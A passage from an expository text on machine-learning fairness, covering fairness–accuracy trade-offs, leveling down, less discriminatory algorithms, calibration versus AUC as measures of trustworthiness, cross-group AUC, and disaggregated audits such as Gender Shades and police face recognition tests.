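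Their frontier is an upper limit that a model may not reach. The calculation allows any combination of true and false positive rates that is no more accurate, overall or within either group, than ordinary training. For the lender, a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups would qualify. Accuracy would stay at 80%, so the frontier would be flat. But the lender's scores can't produce those rates in group B, where a false positive rate of 20% allows a true positive rate of at most 67%. The best the lender can do is 73.5%, and it would need better data or a better model to gain the other 6.5 points.

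### Four public programs

Whether the cost matters in practice depends on how many people are close to the cutoff. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four cases in which an organization can help only a fixed number of people or projects. They had worked with government agencies on three of the cases and built the fourth from public data.

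| Setting | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of jail, for mental health outreach | White and non-white people |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings to inspect for serious violations | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
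| DonorsChoose, a school crowdfunding site | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer and less poor schools |

They measured accuracy by precision (positive predictive value) and fairness by recall (true positive rate). They chose separate cutoffs for each group that equalized recall in one period, then applied those cutoffs to a later period the model had not seen.

Without the adjustment, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The separate cutoffs greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. In Kansas, one percentage point is five people on a list of 500. None of the differences in precision was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84, but their small size is more convincing evidence, since a real loss may not reach significance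 in a small study.

None of the four assumptions clearly failed here. The models were imperfect and their cutoffs came from past data, so the single cutoff was probably not quite the best one for the later period. But the simplest explanation is that fairness did reduce accuracy, by a tiny amount. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that on a short list, people just above and just below the cutoff are about equally likely to have the outcome, so swapping some of them changes accuracy little. They expected a larger loss with longer lists, or when a model predicts much better for one group than for another.

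*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that the loss in the last case can be unlimited. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group are ill. The clinic's records identify every ill person in the first group but give no information about who is ill in the second. If the clinic gives every appointment to an ill person in the first group, it will see 100 ill people. To see the same share of ill people in both groups, as equal opportunity requires, it must give 91 appointments to people picked at random from the second group and nine to ill people in the first, and it will see about 18 ill people in total. If the illness and the appointments were both ten times rarer, equal opportunity would reduce the number of ill people seen by a factor of about 50.

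Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a looser criterion that limits the loss. For each group, it counts only the ill people the clinic could have found by giving that group all of the appointments, which is 100 people in the first group and about ten in the second. The clinic would split its appointments evenly and find half of these people in each group, or 55 in total. This recovers most of the efficiency, but an ill person would have a 50% chance of an appointment in the first group and only a 5% chance in the second. Better records for the second group would improve both efficiency and fairness more than this criterion does.

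### Property taxes

US property taxes show what better data can do. A county estimates what each home would sell for and taxes the owner in proportion. Assessors often know little beyond a home's size, age and construction, so their estimates are too close to the local average. Economists call the resulting tax regressive, because owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value. With a 1% tax, for example, the owner of a $100,000 house valued at $130,000 pays 1.3% of its real value, while the owner of a $500,000 house valued at $450,000 pays 0.9%.

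*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Property tax assessments were regressive in 98% of counties, and counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones. That correlation could have other causes, so the paper also reports two experiments.

The first analysis compared two valuation models in each of 2,059 counties, one using three characteristics of a property and the other using every characteristic available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The second analysis added public census data on each neighborhood, such as income and education but not race, to counties' current assessments. It excluded states that cap increases in assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties.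 Both improved in 229 of those, and one improved at the expense of the other in nine.

These counts cover only the counties where both measures changed significantly, so they don't show that new data would help most counties. Still, if trade-offs were common, more than ten should have appeared.

The assumption that the data are fixed failed here, because Smith and colleagues gave the models more information instead of imposing a fairness constraint. There was room for improvement, since few assessors' offices use statistical models and many ignore fine-grained location. With more features, estimates move away from the average, which corrects the errors that made the tax regressive. The choice of fairness measure also helped, because perfectly accurate assessments automatically produce a proportional tax. Loan decisions are different in that even perfectly accurate ones still refuse different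 shares of A and B. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use the best methods available.

Accuracy can also improve in a way that makes the tax less fair. Owners can appeal an assessment, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals mostly correct overestimates. When they succeed mainly for expensive homes, assessments become more accurate on average and the tax becomes more regressive.

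### Leveling down

A lender can make two groups equal by treating one of them worse, which philosophers call leveling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that many fairness methods do this, either by harming every group or by bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worst-off. They blame the practice of measuring only the gap between groups, because that measure improves equally whether the worse-off group gains or the better-off group loses.

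Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy people in both groups. The lender can do this in two simple ways.

| | Accuracy | Creditworthy refused, A | Creditworthy refused, B | Defaulters given loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 80% | 120 | 60 | 220 |
| Refuse more people in B | 75.9% | 120 | 169 | 193 |
| Approve more people in A | 68.4% | 43 | 60 | 530 |

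The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity with these scores refuses more people in B. It denies loans to 109 creditworthy people there who would otherwise have received them, and it helps nobody in A. A developer who used a computer to maximize accuracy subject to equal opportunity would get this rule.

The lender could instead meet the criterion by approving more people in A, but it would then make 310 more bad loans, and many of those borrowers would suffer. Without better information about group A, both options do considerable harm.

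The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. The list in Kansas always had 500 names, so a place that one person lost went to another, and lowering one group's rate meant raising the other's.

An egalitarian could also defend some leveling down. If creditworthy people in A come to believe that banks aren't for them, and stop applying, then the inequality itself does damage that a count of loans doesn't capture. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell don't rule out such a defense, but they object that researchers in the field rarely do the measurement and analysis it requires. They propose to start from the harms people suffer instead of the gap. This seems right, because a lender that proposes to refuse 109 more creditworthy people should be able to name someone who benefits.

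A different measure of fairness can remove the incentive. The frontier that Wilms and Heitz describe also covers the maximin principle, which scores a rule by how well the worst-off group does. Refusing more people in B would not improve that score, because A would be no better off. Approving more people in A would improve it, though the lender would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

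### Equally accurate models with different gaps

The trade-off argument compares the most accurate rule with the rules that a fairness requirement allows. But several models may share the highest accuracy, or come so close to it that the difference can't be detected. Researchers call this model multiplicity. If the lender had trained a second model with a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, it would also be 80% accurate, but it would refuse 54% of A and 43% of B, instead of 60% and 30%. A lender that trained only the first model would not learn that its larger gap in refusal rates was avoidable.

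Under disparate-impact law, a plaintiff can win by showing that an equally effective practice would have burdened the affected group less. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes two earlier attempts to apply that idea to models. Black and colleagues argued that because multiplicity gives firms so much choice, the firm, not the plaintiff, should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. Gillis and colleagues showed how to do this search for linear models, which add up weighted features. Their optimization method limits both false positives and false negatives on a fixed dataset.

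Laufer and colleagues tested a simpler search on the census income data. They drew random samples from the training data, trained a new model on each, and kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate evaluation set. They then measured that model's gap on a third set. As they trained more models, up to 100, the gap on the third set shrank on average, and the chosen model performed as well as before. The search doesn't reliably find the best model, because some of the gap on the evaluation set is due to chance. In some of their other tests, the method didn't reduce the gap without worsening performance.

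### How far a search can go

A firm might say that no fairer model of equal quality can exist. Laufer and colleagues proved that this defense works only for firms that are already very accurate. Suppose the lender could predict every default. It would refuse 560 people in A and 380 in B, and to equalize those numbers it would have to make 180 wrong decisions. That is 9% of all 2,000 applicants, so accuracy would be 91%. Any lender less accurate than that could, in principle, have equal selection rates with no loss of accuracy. Their theorem gives this limit for any population. If a firm's benefit is its true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times its false positive rate, where "positive" now means a creditworthy person or an approved loan, the limit is

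$$U^*=1-\min\!\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\,\frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1-b_2).$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the shares of creditworthy people in the two groups, with $b_1 > b_2$. The groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, and the population contains $n_+$ creditworthy people and $n_-$ others.

The lender's accuracy, at 80%, is well below 91%. But the proof relies on knowing the true outcomes when choosing decisions. With only its existing scores, the lender can't exceed 71% accuracy under equal selection. The theorem therefore shows that a fairer rule of equal accuracy is mathematically possible, but not whether anyone can build one from the data a lender has.

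Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They also found an efficient method that gets as close as one likes to the smallest possible gap, provided the firm knows the true probabilities. So if a court ignores trivial improvements, a firm has a weak excuse when it says that the very best rule is too hard to find.

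The most serious limit is statistical, because a plaintiff who has the lender's old data and a list of its recent applicants can always produce a rule that looks better. The rule could approve exactly the people in the old data who repaid, and everyone on the recent list. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Developers normally catch this by testing a model on data that nobody used to build it, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have seen all the data.

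Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on future applicants. A court must find it reasonable to expect the alternative to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap. Simple models are more credible by this test, because complicated ones more easily fit chance patterns in the data. Two models may look identical when a firm chooses between them, and only data on later applicants may show that the rejected one had the smaller gap. Those data are the best guide to what the firm should do next, but it would be harsh to use them to judge whether it did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide whether to use them that way.

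*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test to deal with limited data. It uses a stricter definition, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate for *each* group and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. The lender's rule of refusing more people in B would not qualify, since it makes predictions for B less accurate. The test assumes that no such alternative exists unless the data provide strong enough evidence of one. A lender with few applicants from a minority group could therefore pass even though a better model was available.

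## Accuracy, calibration and ranking as evidence of trustworthiness

A court comparing two lending models, or a hospital choosing which model to buy, needs some measure of which one to rely on more. Accuracy, calibration and AUC are the usual candidates, and each can favor a different model. Accuracy is the most popular. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions reported accuracy, while at the third, on health, AUC was more common. Fewer than 15% reported the Brier score or a similar measure. Accuracy's weakness is that it counts every mistake equally. In prostate cancer screening, it gives a needless treatment that leaves a man impotent the same weight as a missed cancer that kills him.

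### The case for calibration

People can use a calibrated score for decisions that its maker never planned for. A lender, for example, can set its threshold using only the costs of lending to someone who defaults and of rejecting someone who would have repaid. If the scores overstated the risk, the lender would first have to work out from its own records how often borrowers with a score of 0.5 default.

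But a score can be calibrated without distinguishing between applicants. If a model gave every one of the hypothetical lender's applicants a score of 0.47, their overall default rate, the lender could only refuse everyone or no one. A defender of calibration can reply that a score should also use all the relevant evidence. That seems right, but it is a separate requirement that a test of calibration doesn't check.

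The Brier score checks both. It is 0.249 for the useless model and 0.16 for the lender's real one. It also has a meaning in terms of decisions, which Flores and colleagues trace to work from the 1960s. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs $c$, a missed default costs $1-c$, and the lender sets its threshold at $c$. If $L(c)$ is the average loss per applicant, then

$$\text{Brier score} = 2\int_0^1 L(c)\,dc.$$

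The lender's average loss over all possible values of $c$ is 0.08, half its Brier score.

Most of those values are irrelevant to any particular user. Doctors recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, which different authorities have put at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models of that risk, including one they had trained to do well near 2%. That model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, but its average loss over the range from 1.66% to 3% was 18% lower than theirs. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for its purpose.

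### Trustworthiness as competence

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, reject calibration as the test of trustworthiness and argue for ranking instead. They start from the philosophical idea that trust always concerns a task, so they ask whether a model is trustworthy *to do* something. They require competence but not motives, such as the goodwill in Ryan's account of trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Annette Baier required such a motive, while Katherine Hawley rejected the requirement.

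The theory covers tasks in which somebody uses a score to make yes-or-no decisions and wants the best results. A utility function $U$ says how good each result is, for example by giving a value to each cell of the confusion matrix. Let $V_U(f)$ be the highest expected utility that anyone can get by applying a threshold to the scores of model $f$. The model is trustworthy for a class of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ if

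$$V_U(f)\;\ge\;V_U(g)\quad\text{for every } U \text{ in } \mathcal{U} \text{ and every model } g.$$

A trustworthy model is therefore one that no other model can beat on any task in the class. Vashistha and Farahi divide this into three conditions:

- Reliance: the best decisions for the task can be made by applying a threshold to a score.
- Competence: no other model achieves higher utility, as the inequality requires.
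- Confidence: test data give statistical support for the claim of competence.

The ideal model gives each applicant the true probability of default among people with the same features. The main theorem is that any model that ranks applicants in the same order as the ideal one is also trustworthy, even if its scores are wrong as probabilities. Such a model's threshold can be set to the score it gives the person with the lowest true risk among those the ideal model would flag. Since the order is the same, both models then flag exactly the same people and achieve the same utility.

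One further theorem applies this to utilities that assign fixed values to correct and incorrect decisions. Another applies it to utilities that also reward selecting members of a particular group, as a college might when it wants more students from poor districts. In the second case, the best policy is to select the highest-ranked people within each group, so correct ranking is again enough.

AUC measures ranking. Vashistha and Farahi prove that a model that ranks cases correctly has the same AUC as the ideal model, and argue that AUC should therefore be the preferred measure of trustworthiness.

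The definition is less demanding than it sounds, because the ideal model uses the same features as the model under test. The bank that scored people only by neighborhood ranked neighborhoods correctly, even though it refused 70% of creditworthy applicants in group A. No other model that uses only the neighborhood can do better, so the bank's model is trustworthy by this definition, which does not test the bank's choice to ignore credit histories.

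### The simulation

Vashistha and Farahi illustrate the theory with 400 simulated datasets of 15,000 people each. Three random features determine each person's true probability of the outcome,

$$p=\sigma(0.5X_1-X_2+0.5X_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. They compared three models. The ideal one used $p$ itself. A second added 1 inside the brackets, which kept the order but made every score too high. A third left out $X_3$, which kept the scores calibrated but lost information. (Strictly, it is very slightly overconfident: people it scores at 0.73 have the outcome about 72% of the time.)

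The third model scored better than the second on calibration error, the Brier score and accuracy. But when each model used its best threshold, the second did as well as the ideal model, and the third consistently did worse.

The simulation shows that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness in this sense. It doesn't show that calibration is unimportant, because the third model lost because it lacked information, and the second won only after somebody had found its best threshold. Suppose the lender's software overstated the odds of default about sevenfold, so that scores of 0.2 and 0.8 became 0.65 and 0.97. The order of the scores and the AUC would not change, but a lender that kept its threshold at 0.5 would refuse everyone, and its accuracy would fall from 80% to 47%. Moving the threshold to 0.8 would restore the accuracy, but the lender would need outcome data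 to discover that. The theory measures how well a perfectly informed user could do with a model, and a buyer should also care how well an ordinary user will do.

### The housing survey

Vashistha and Farahi also tested real data, using 48,660 households from the 2019 American Housing Survey to predict which ones owned their homes. They compared a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and nearest neighbors. Their measure of utility is the share of correct predictions at the model's best threshold, so it differs from accuracy only in the choice of threshold.

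| | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.797 ± 0.003 | 0.788 ± 0.004 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 ± 0.005 | 0.736 ± 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.182 ± 0.001 | 0.177 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum utility | 0.744 ± 0.004 | 0.739 ± 0.004 |

Logistic regression has better accuracy and a better Brier score. The random forest has a higher AUC and a higher maximum utility, and the paper concludes that AUC is the more reliable guide.

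The gap in utility is five households in a thousand. If the two margins are independent standard errors, the difference has a standard error of nearly 0.006 and could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models split by split might give a more precise answer, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It does report that the random forest stayed ahead when the penalties for the two mistakes varied. In another experiment, tuning the nearest-neighbors model by AUC also gave higher utility than tuning it by accuracy.

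The paper's three other datasets are less favorable to AUC. For predicting income, every measure ranked the best model first. For predicting bankruptcy, AUC, accuracy and the Brier score all ranked the random forest first, but its maximum utility was only 0.971, against 0.968 for logistic regression, despite an AUC of 0.928 against 0.576. Few of the companies failed, so predicting that none would fail was already right about 97% of the time. For diagnosing breast cancer, the paper says that the random forest had the highest AUC, but its table gives logistic regression 0.990 and the random forest 0.989. The random forest had the higher utility (0.966 to 0.961), and accuracy and the Brier score ranked it first. Over the four datasets, AUC and accuracy each ranked the best model first three times. Most of these gaps are well within the margins of error.

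A later paper also shows how fragile the housing result is. In *I-trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2025) trained the same two kinds of model on the same survey, and the random forest did better on both accuracy and the Brier score. Both models were about 75% to 76% accurate, so changing how they were trained mattered more than the choice between them had in 2024.

### When a higher AUC means a worse model

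The argument from the theorem to the advice also has a gap. The theorem is about models that rank perfectly, but buyers have to choose between imperfect ones, and the one with the higher AUC can be worse. Suppose 100 of 200 applicants will default. Model P gives a high score to 50 of the defaulters and nobody else. Model Q gives a high score to 80 defaulters and 20 people who would repay. P has an AUC of 0.75 and Q has 0.80. Suppose also that a bad loan costs the lender 1 unit and a wrongful refusal costs 5. A lender using P refuses the 50 high scorers and makes 50 bad loans, at a cost of 50. With Q, refusing the high scorers costs $20\times5+20=120$, so the lender does better to approve everyone, at a cost of 100, which is twice the cost with P.

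Among the breast cancer models in Flores and colleagues, for example, the one that did best at the thresholds doctors use had an AUC of 0.591, below the 0.601 and 0.606 of the two logistic regressions. Flores and colleagues do recommend AUC when the number of places is fixed but unknown at the time the model is chosen, as with intensive care beds. Even then, a good AUC can come mostly from accurate ranking in the middle of the list. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FairPOT*, give the example of a disease that affects 3% of patients, where doctors may look only at the top 10% of scores. They propose measuring the ranking within that top section alone.

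The condition of confidence is even harder to meet. A random forest with an AUC of 0.797 is trustworthy if the ideal model would score the same, but not if the ideal model would reach 0.9. Nobody knows the ideal figure for real data, which Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge makes their hypothesis test difficult. So for now, AUC can show that one model ranks cases better than another, but not that either is trustworthy in their sense.

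They also don't claim that ranking is enough for every task. Their 2025 paper considers estimation, such as using predicted probabilities to infer the gap in homeownership between Black and non-Black households. The user adds up the scores themselves, so errors in them matter, and the scores must be calibrated within every subgroup relevant to the estimate. Both models got the gap wrong, including the random forest, which had the better accuracy and Brier score.

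### Correct within each group, wrong between them

Vashistha and Farahi also prove that a model is trustworthy if it ranks people correctly within each of two groups, even if it misranks people across them. They add that this holds only if the user knows or can learn the groups. This condition matters when, for example, groups A and B each have 300 applicants with the same mix of risks, but the model inflates the scores in A.

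| True default rate | Applicants in each group | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The scores rank people perfectly by risk within each group, but no single threshold gives the right decisions in both groups. A lender that considers refusing a creditworthy applicant as bad as approving one who defaults should refuse only the people with a 70% risk, and it can do so with a threshold of 0.85 for A and 0.5 for B. If it uses 0.5 for both groups, it refuses 200 people in A and 100 in B. Those refused include 100 of the 190 creditworthy people in A (53%) and 30 of the 190 in B (16%), although the groups are equally risky. If it uses 0.85 for both, it makes the right decisions in A but approves everyone in B, including the 70 high-risk applicants who default.

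Separate thresholds therefore supply some of the information that the model should supply. The formal definition allows the threshold to depend on a person's features, but this dependence must be limited. If the lender could choose a different threshold for each applicant, even the model that gave everyone 0.47 would count as trustworthy, because the thresholds would contain all the information about who was likely to default.

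### Cross-group AUC

A vendor could truthfully report that the model with inflated scores has an AUC of 0.787 in both groups. Northpointe used a similar comparison to defend COMPAS. Kallus and Zhou (2019) point out in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that an AUC for group A compares defaulters in A only with repayers in A, even though applicants from both groups compete with each other. They therefore define a cross-group AUC (xAUC), the probability that a random defaulter from one group scores above a random repayer from the other.

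The overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group figures. Writing $S_{1}^{g}$ for the score of a random defaulter in group $g$ and $S_{0}^{h}$ for that of a random repayer in group $h$,

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{g,h}P(G=g\mid Y=1)\,P(G=h\mid Y=0)\,P(S_{1}^{g}>S_{0}^{h}),$$

with ties counted as half. Each weight is the share of all defaulter–repayer pairs that come from those two groups. The original lender and the one with inflated scores compare as follows.

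| Defaulter from | Repayer from | Original lender | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.792 | 0.787 |
| B | B | 0.767 | 0.787 |
| A | B | 0.880 | 0.986 |
| B | A | 0.679 | 0.301 |
| Everyone | Everyone | 0.798 | 0.715 |

With the inflated scores, a defaulter from B scores above a repayer from A only 30% of the time. The model scores group A too high overall, but the equal within-group AUCs don't show this. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn against comparing AUCs between groups for this reason. When there are more than two groups, they compare each group with all the others combined.

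The original lender also has a large cross-group gap, of 0.880 to 0.679, even though its scores are calibrated in both groups. The gap comes from the difference in base rates, which produces the imbalance in average scores that Kleinberg and colleagues proved unavoidable. Because a cross-group gap can come from either a biased score or a calibrated one, an auditor needs to check calibration within each group to tell which. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that both kinds of gap disappear if a model separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, but few models come close.

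Kallus and Zhou found such gaps in real data. They trained a model on ProPublica's COMPAS records to predict violent reoffending, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the model rated the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time. The gap was about as large when they trained a model to rank well.

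Kallus and Zhou's clearest example is heart disease. In data from the Framingham study, the within-group AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. A man who developed the disease scored above a woman who didn't 79.5% of the time, while a woman who developed it scored above a man who didn't 73.7% of the time. If a clinic offered preventive care to the highest scorers, women who would develop the disease would lose places to men who wouldn't more often than the reverse. Kallus and Zhou caution that calling such a gap unfair assumes we should compare randomly chosen people with each outcome, regardless of how common the outcome is in each group.

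They also equalized the cross-group figures by transforming one group's scores. This kept the order within that group and lowered the overall AUC only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730 on COMPAS. But such a transformation generally destroys calibration, and they present it mainly to show how much the scores would have to be distorted to make the figures equal.

A model can also favor one group and still have the highest possible AUC. Suppose the inflated scores in A were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with those in B unchanged. No one would then score above a person of higher risk, but everyone in A would score above the people in B with the same risk. The overall AUC would be 0.787, the best possible with these applicants, because breaking ties between people with the same risk does not change AUC on average. If the lender could investigate only the 100 highest scorers, all of them would come from A, though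 100 people in each group have a 70% risk.

### Can a score be unfair before anyone uses it?

Vashistha and Farahi hold that a score "cannot be characterized as fair or unfair" until somebody uses it to make decisions. On their view, trustworthiness is a property of the model, and fairness depends on the choice of utility function.

This view has considerable merit. A score that nobody uses does not deny anyone a loan. The same score can also help or harm the people ranked highest, depending on how it is used. Johnson County used its scores to offer mental health care, while a court might use similar ones to keep people in jail. Ranking one group too high by mistake would benefit that group in the first case and harm it in the second.

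The claim is weaker where the score itself determines how people are treated. Liu and colleagues observe that a patient with a score of 0.7 may be seen before one with 0.6 even when both are above the threshold for treatment. Kallus and Zhou add that lenders use predicted risk to set interest rates as well as to approve loans. In such cases, a group with inflated scores is seen sooner or pays more interest, and changing the threshold later doesn't correct the error.

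The claim also assumes that users are free to treat the groups differently. A user who is allowed to set separate thresholds can completely undo the inflation in A, so it makes sense to blame that user for unfair decisions. But a US lender that set thresholds by race would risk liability for disparate treatment, and Kallus and Zhou note that such legal constraints tend to impose a single threshold. With a single threshold, whoever built the inflated score has already ruled out every policy that would treat equally risky people in A and B alike, except refusing or approving everyone.

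## How average scores hide unequal error rates

A buyer who has chosen a measure also has to ask whose results it averages. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on patients of whom 95% belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority. The model is right about 95% of the majority and 65% of the minority. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.65=0.935.$$

If minority patients make up 5% of all patients, and a model is right about 65% of them and 95% of the others, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. That is only 1.5 percentage points lower than if it worked as well for minority patients as for the others, even though minority patients are seven times as likely to get a wrong result. The model could even be wrong about every minority patient and still reach 93.5%, as long as it was right about 98.4% of the others.

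Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of patients in the test. If half the patients came from the minority, the same model would be 80% accurate. A developer whose goal is overall accuracy has little reason to improve accuracy for the minority first, because closing the gap would add 1.5 points, the same gain as a 1.6-point improvement for the majority.

The usual remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's performance separately for each group. It works only with a suitable measure. The hypothetical lender is 80% accurate in both of its groups, so a report of accuracy by group would show no gap. Accuracy within a group is itself an average, over people who default and people who repay:

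$$\text{accuracy}=p\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-p)(1-\text{FPR}).$$

A lending model's accuracy for a group is the share of people who default times the fraction of them it refuses, plus the share who repay times the fraction of them it approves. In group A this is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727, and in group B it is 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.903. Both come to 0.80, because the model wrongly refuses more of the people who would repay in A (27%, against 10% in B) but misses more of the defaults in B (37%, against 14% in A). To see this difference, an auditor has to separate people by outcome as well as by group.

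### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known disaggregated evaluation, audited three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold the products, and none of the three companies reported accuracy on existing benchmarks in its documentation.

Existing collections of test photographs were a poor basis for an audit. In the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of them, a US government benchmark. They therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The audit, in April and May 2017, produced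 these error rates:

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for well over half of each product's errors. Microsoft's overall accuracy would have been 97.8% instead of 93.7% if the test had used the government benchmark's mix of people and each group's error rate had stayed the same.

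The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures are consistent only if they are the share of each group that a product misclassified. In the South African portraits, for example, Microsoft's product misclassified no men, so every face it labeled female belonged to a woman. Its positive predictive value for women was therefore 100%, yet the paper reports 76.2% for darker-skinned women.

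Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain the gaps. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results on the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of both skin types. On these, Microsoft's error rate was 23.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for everyone else. This doesn't prove that skin tone itself causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data may be correlated with darker skin.

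All three companies released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the audit and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The contrast suggests that the improvement came from public exposure and not only from general progress in the technology.

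### Official tests since then

Official tests don't show how the gap in gender classification has changed. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) lists only one NIST face analysis report on that task, from 2015. The closest recent tests cover software that estimates age. In 2024 NIST found that the average error on visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 in a decade, but that errors were almost always larger for female faces. Disparities were smaller among the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 update, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

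Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's false match rates for the demographic groups it handles best and worst, so a good average can't hide a high rate for one group. Poor lighting can cause software to miss true matches for people with dark skin. False match rates also vary between groups, even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups.

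The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives detailed results by combination of sex and ethnicity for the Cognitec software that British police use to search a national database for a suspect's face. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras, to search about 180,000 police custody photographs. When the volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

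That near-perfect average applies only to people who are in the database. When a person isn't there, any match is false, and police set a threshold to screen out weak matches. With the threshold at 0.8, the shares of such searches that returned a false match were:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
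| Everyone | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Someone who saw only the results by sex and by ethnicity would find no rate above 5.5%. They would miss the rate for Black women and the fact that Black men had almost as few false matches as white men. The people at risk are those in the database, because a false match can make them suspects.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches but created a different gap. When the right person was in the database, the software then found them in 99% of searches for Asian men and 83% for Black men.

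### Groups that pass separately and fail together

In the British test, the separate results at least gave a hint of the problem. They can also conceal one completely. Suppose 400 creditworthy people apply for loans, 100 from each combination of group and sex, and the lender refuses these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 0 | 40 of 200 |
| Group B | 0 | 40 | 40 of 200 |
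| Both | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The refusal rate is 20% for groups A and B and for each sex, but 40% for women in A and men in B, and zero for everyone else. Kearns and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

An auditor can check four combinations by hand, but five characteristics with four categories each define 3,124 groups, counting every combination of one to five characteristics. Kearns and colleagues developed an efficient way to search such groups that works for some measures of error, but Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, point out that it isn't obvious how to extend such methods to other measures, including AUC.

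### Multicalibration

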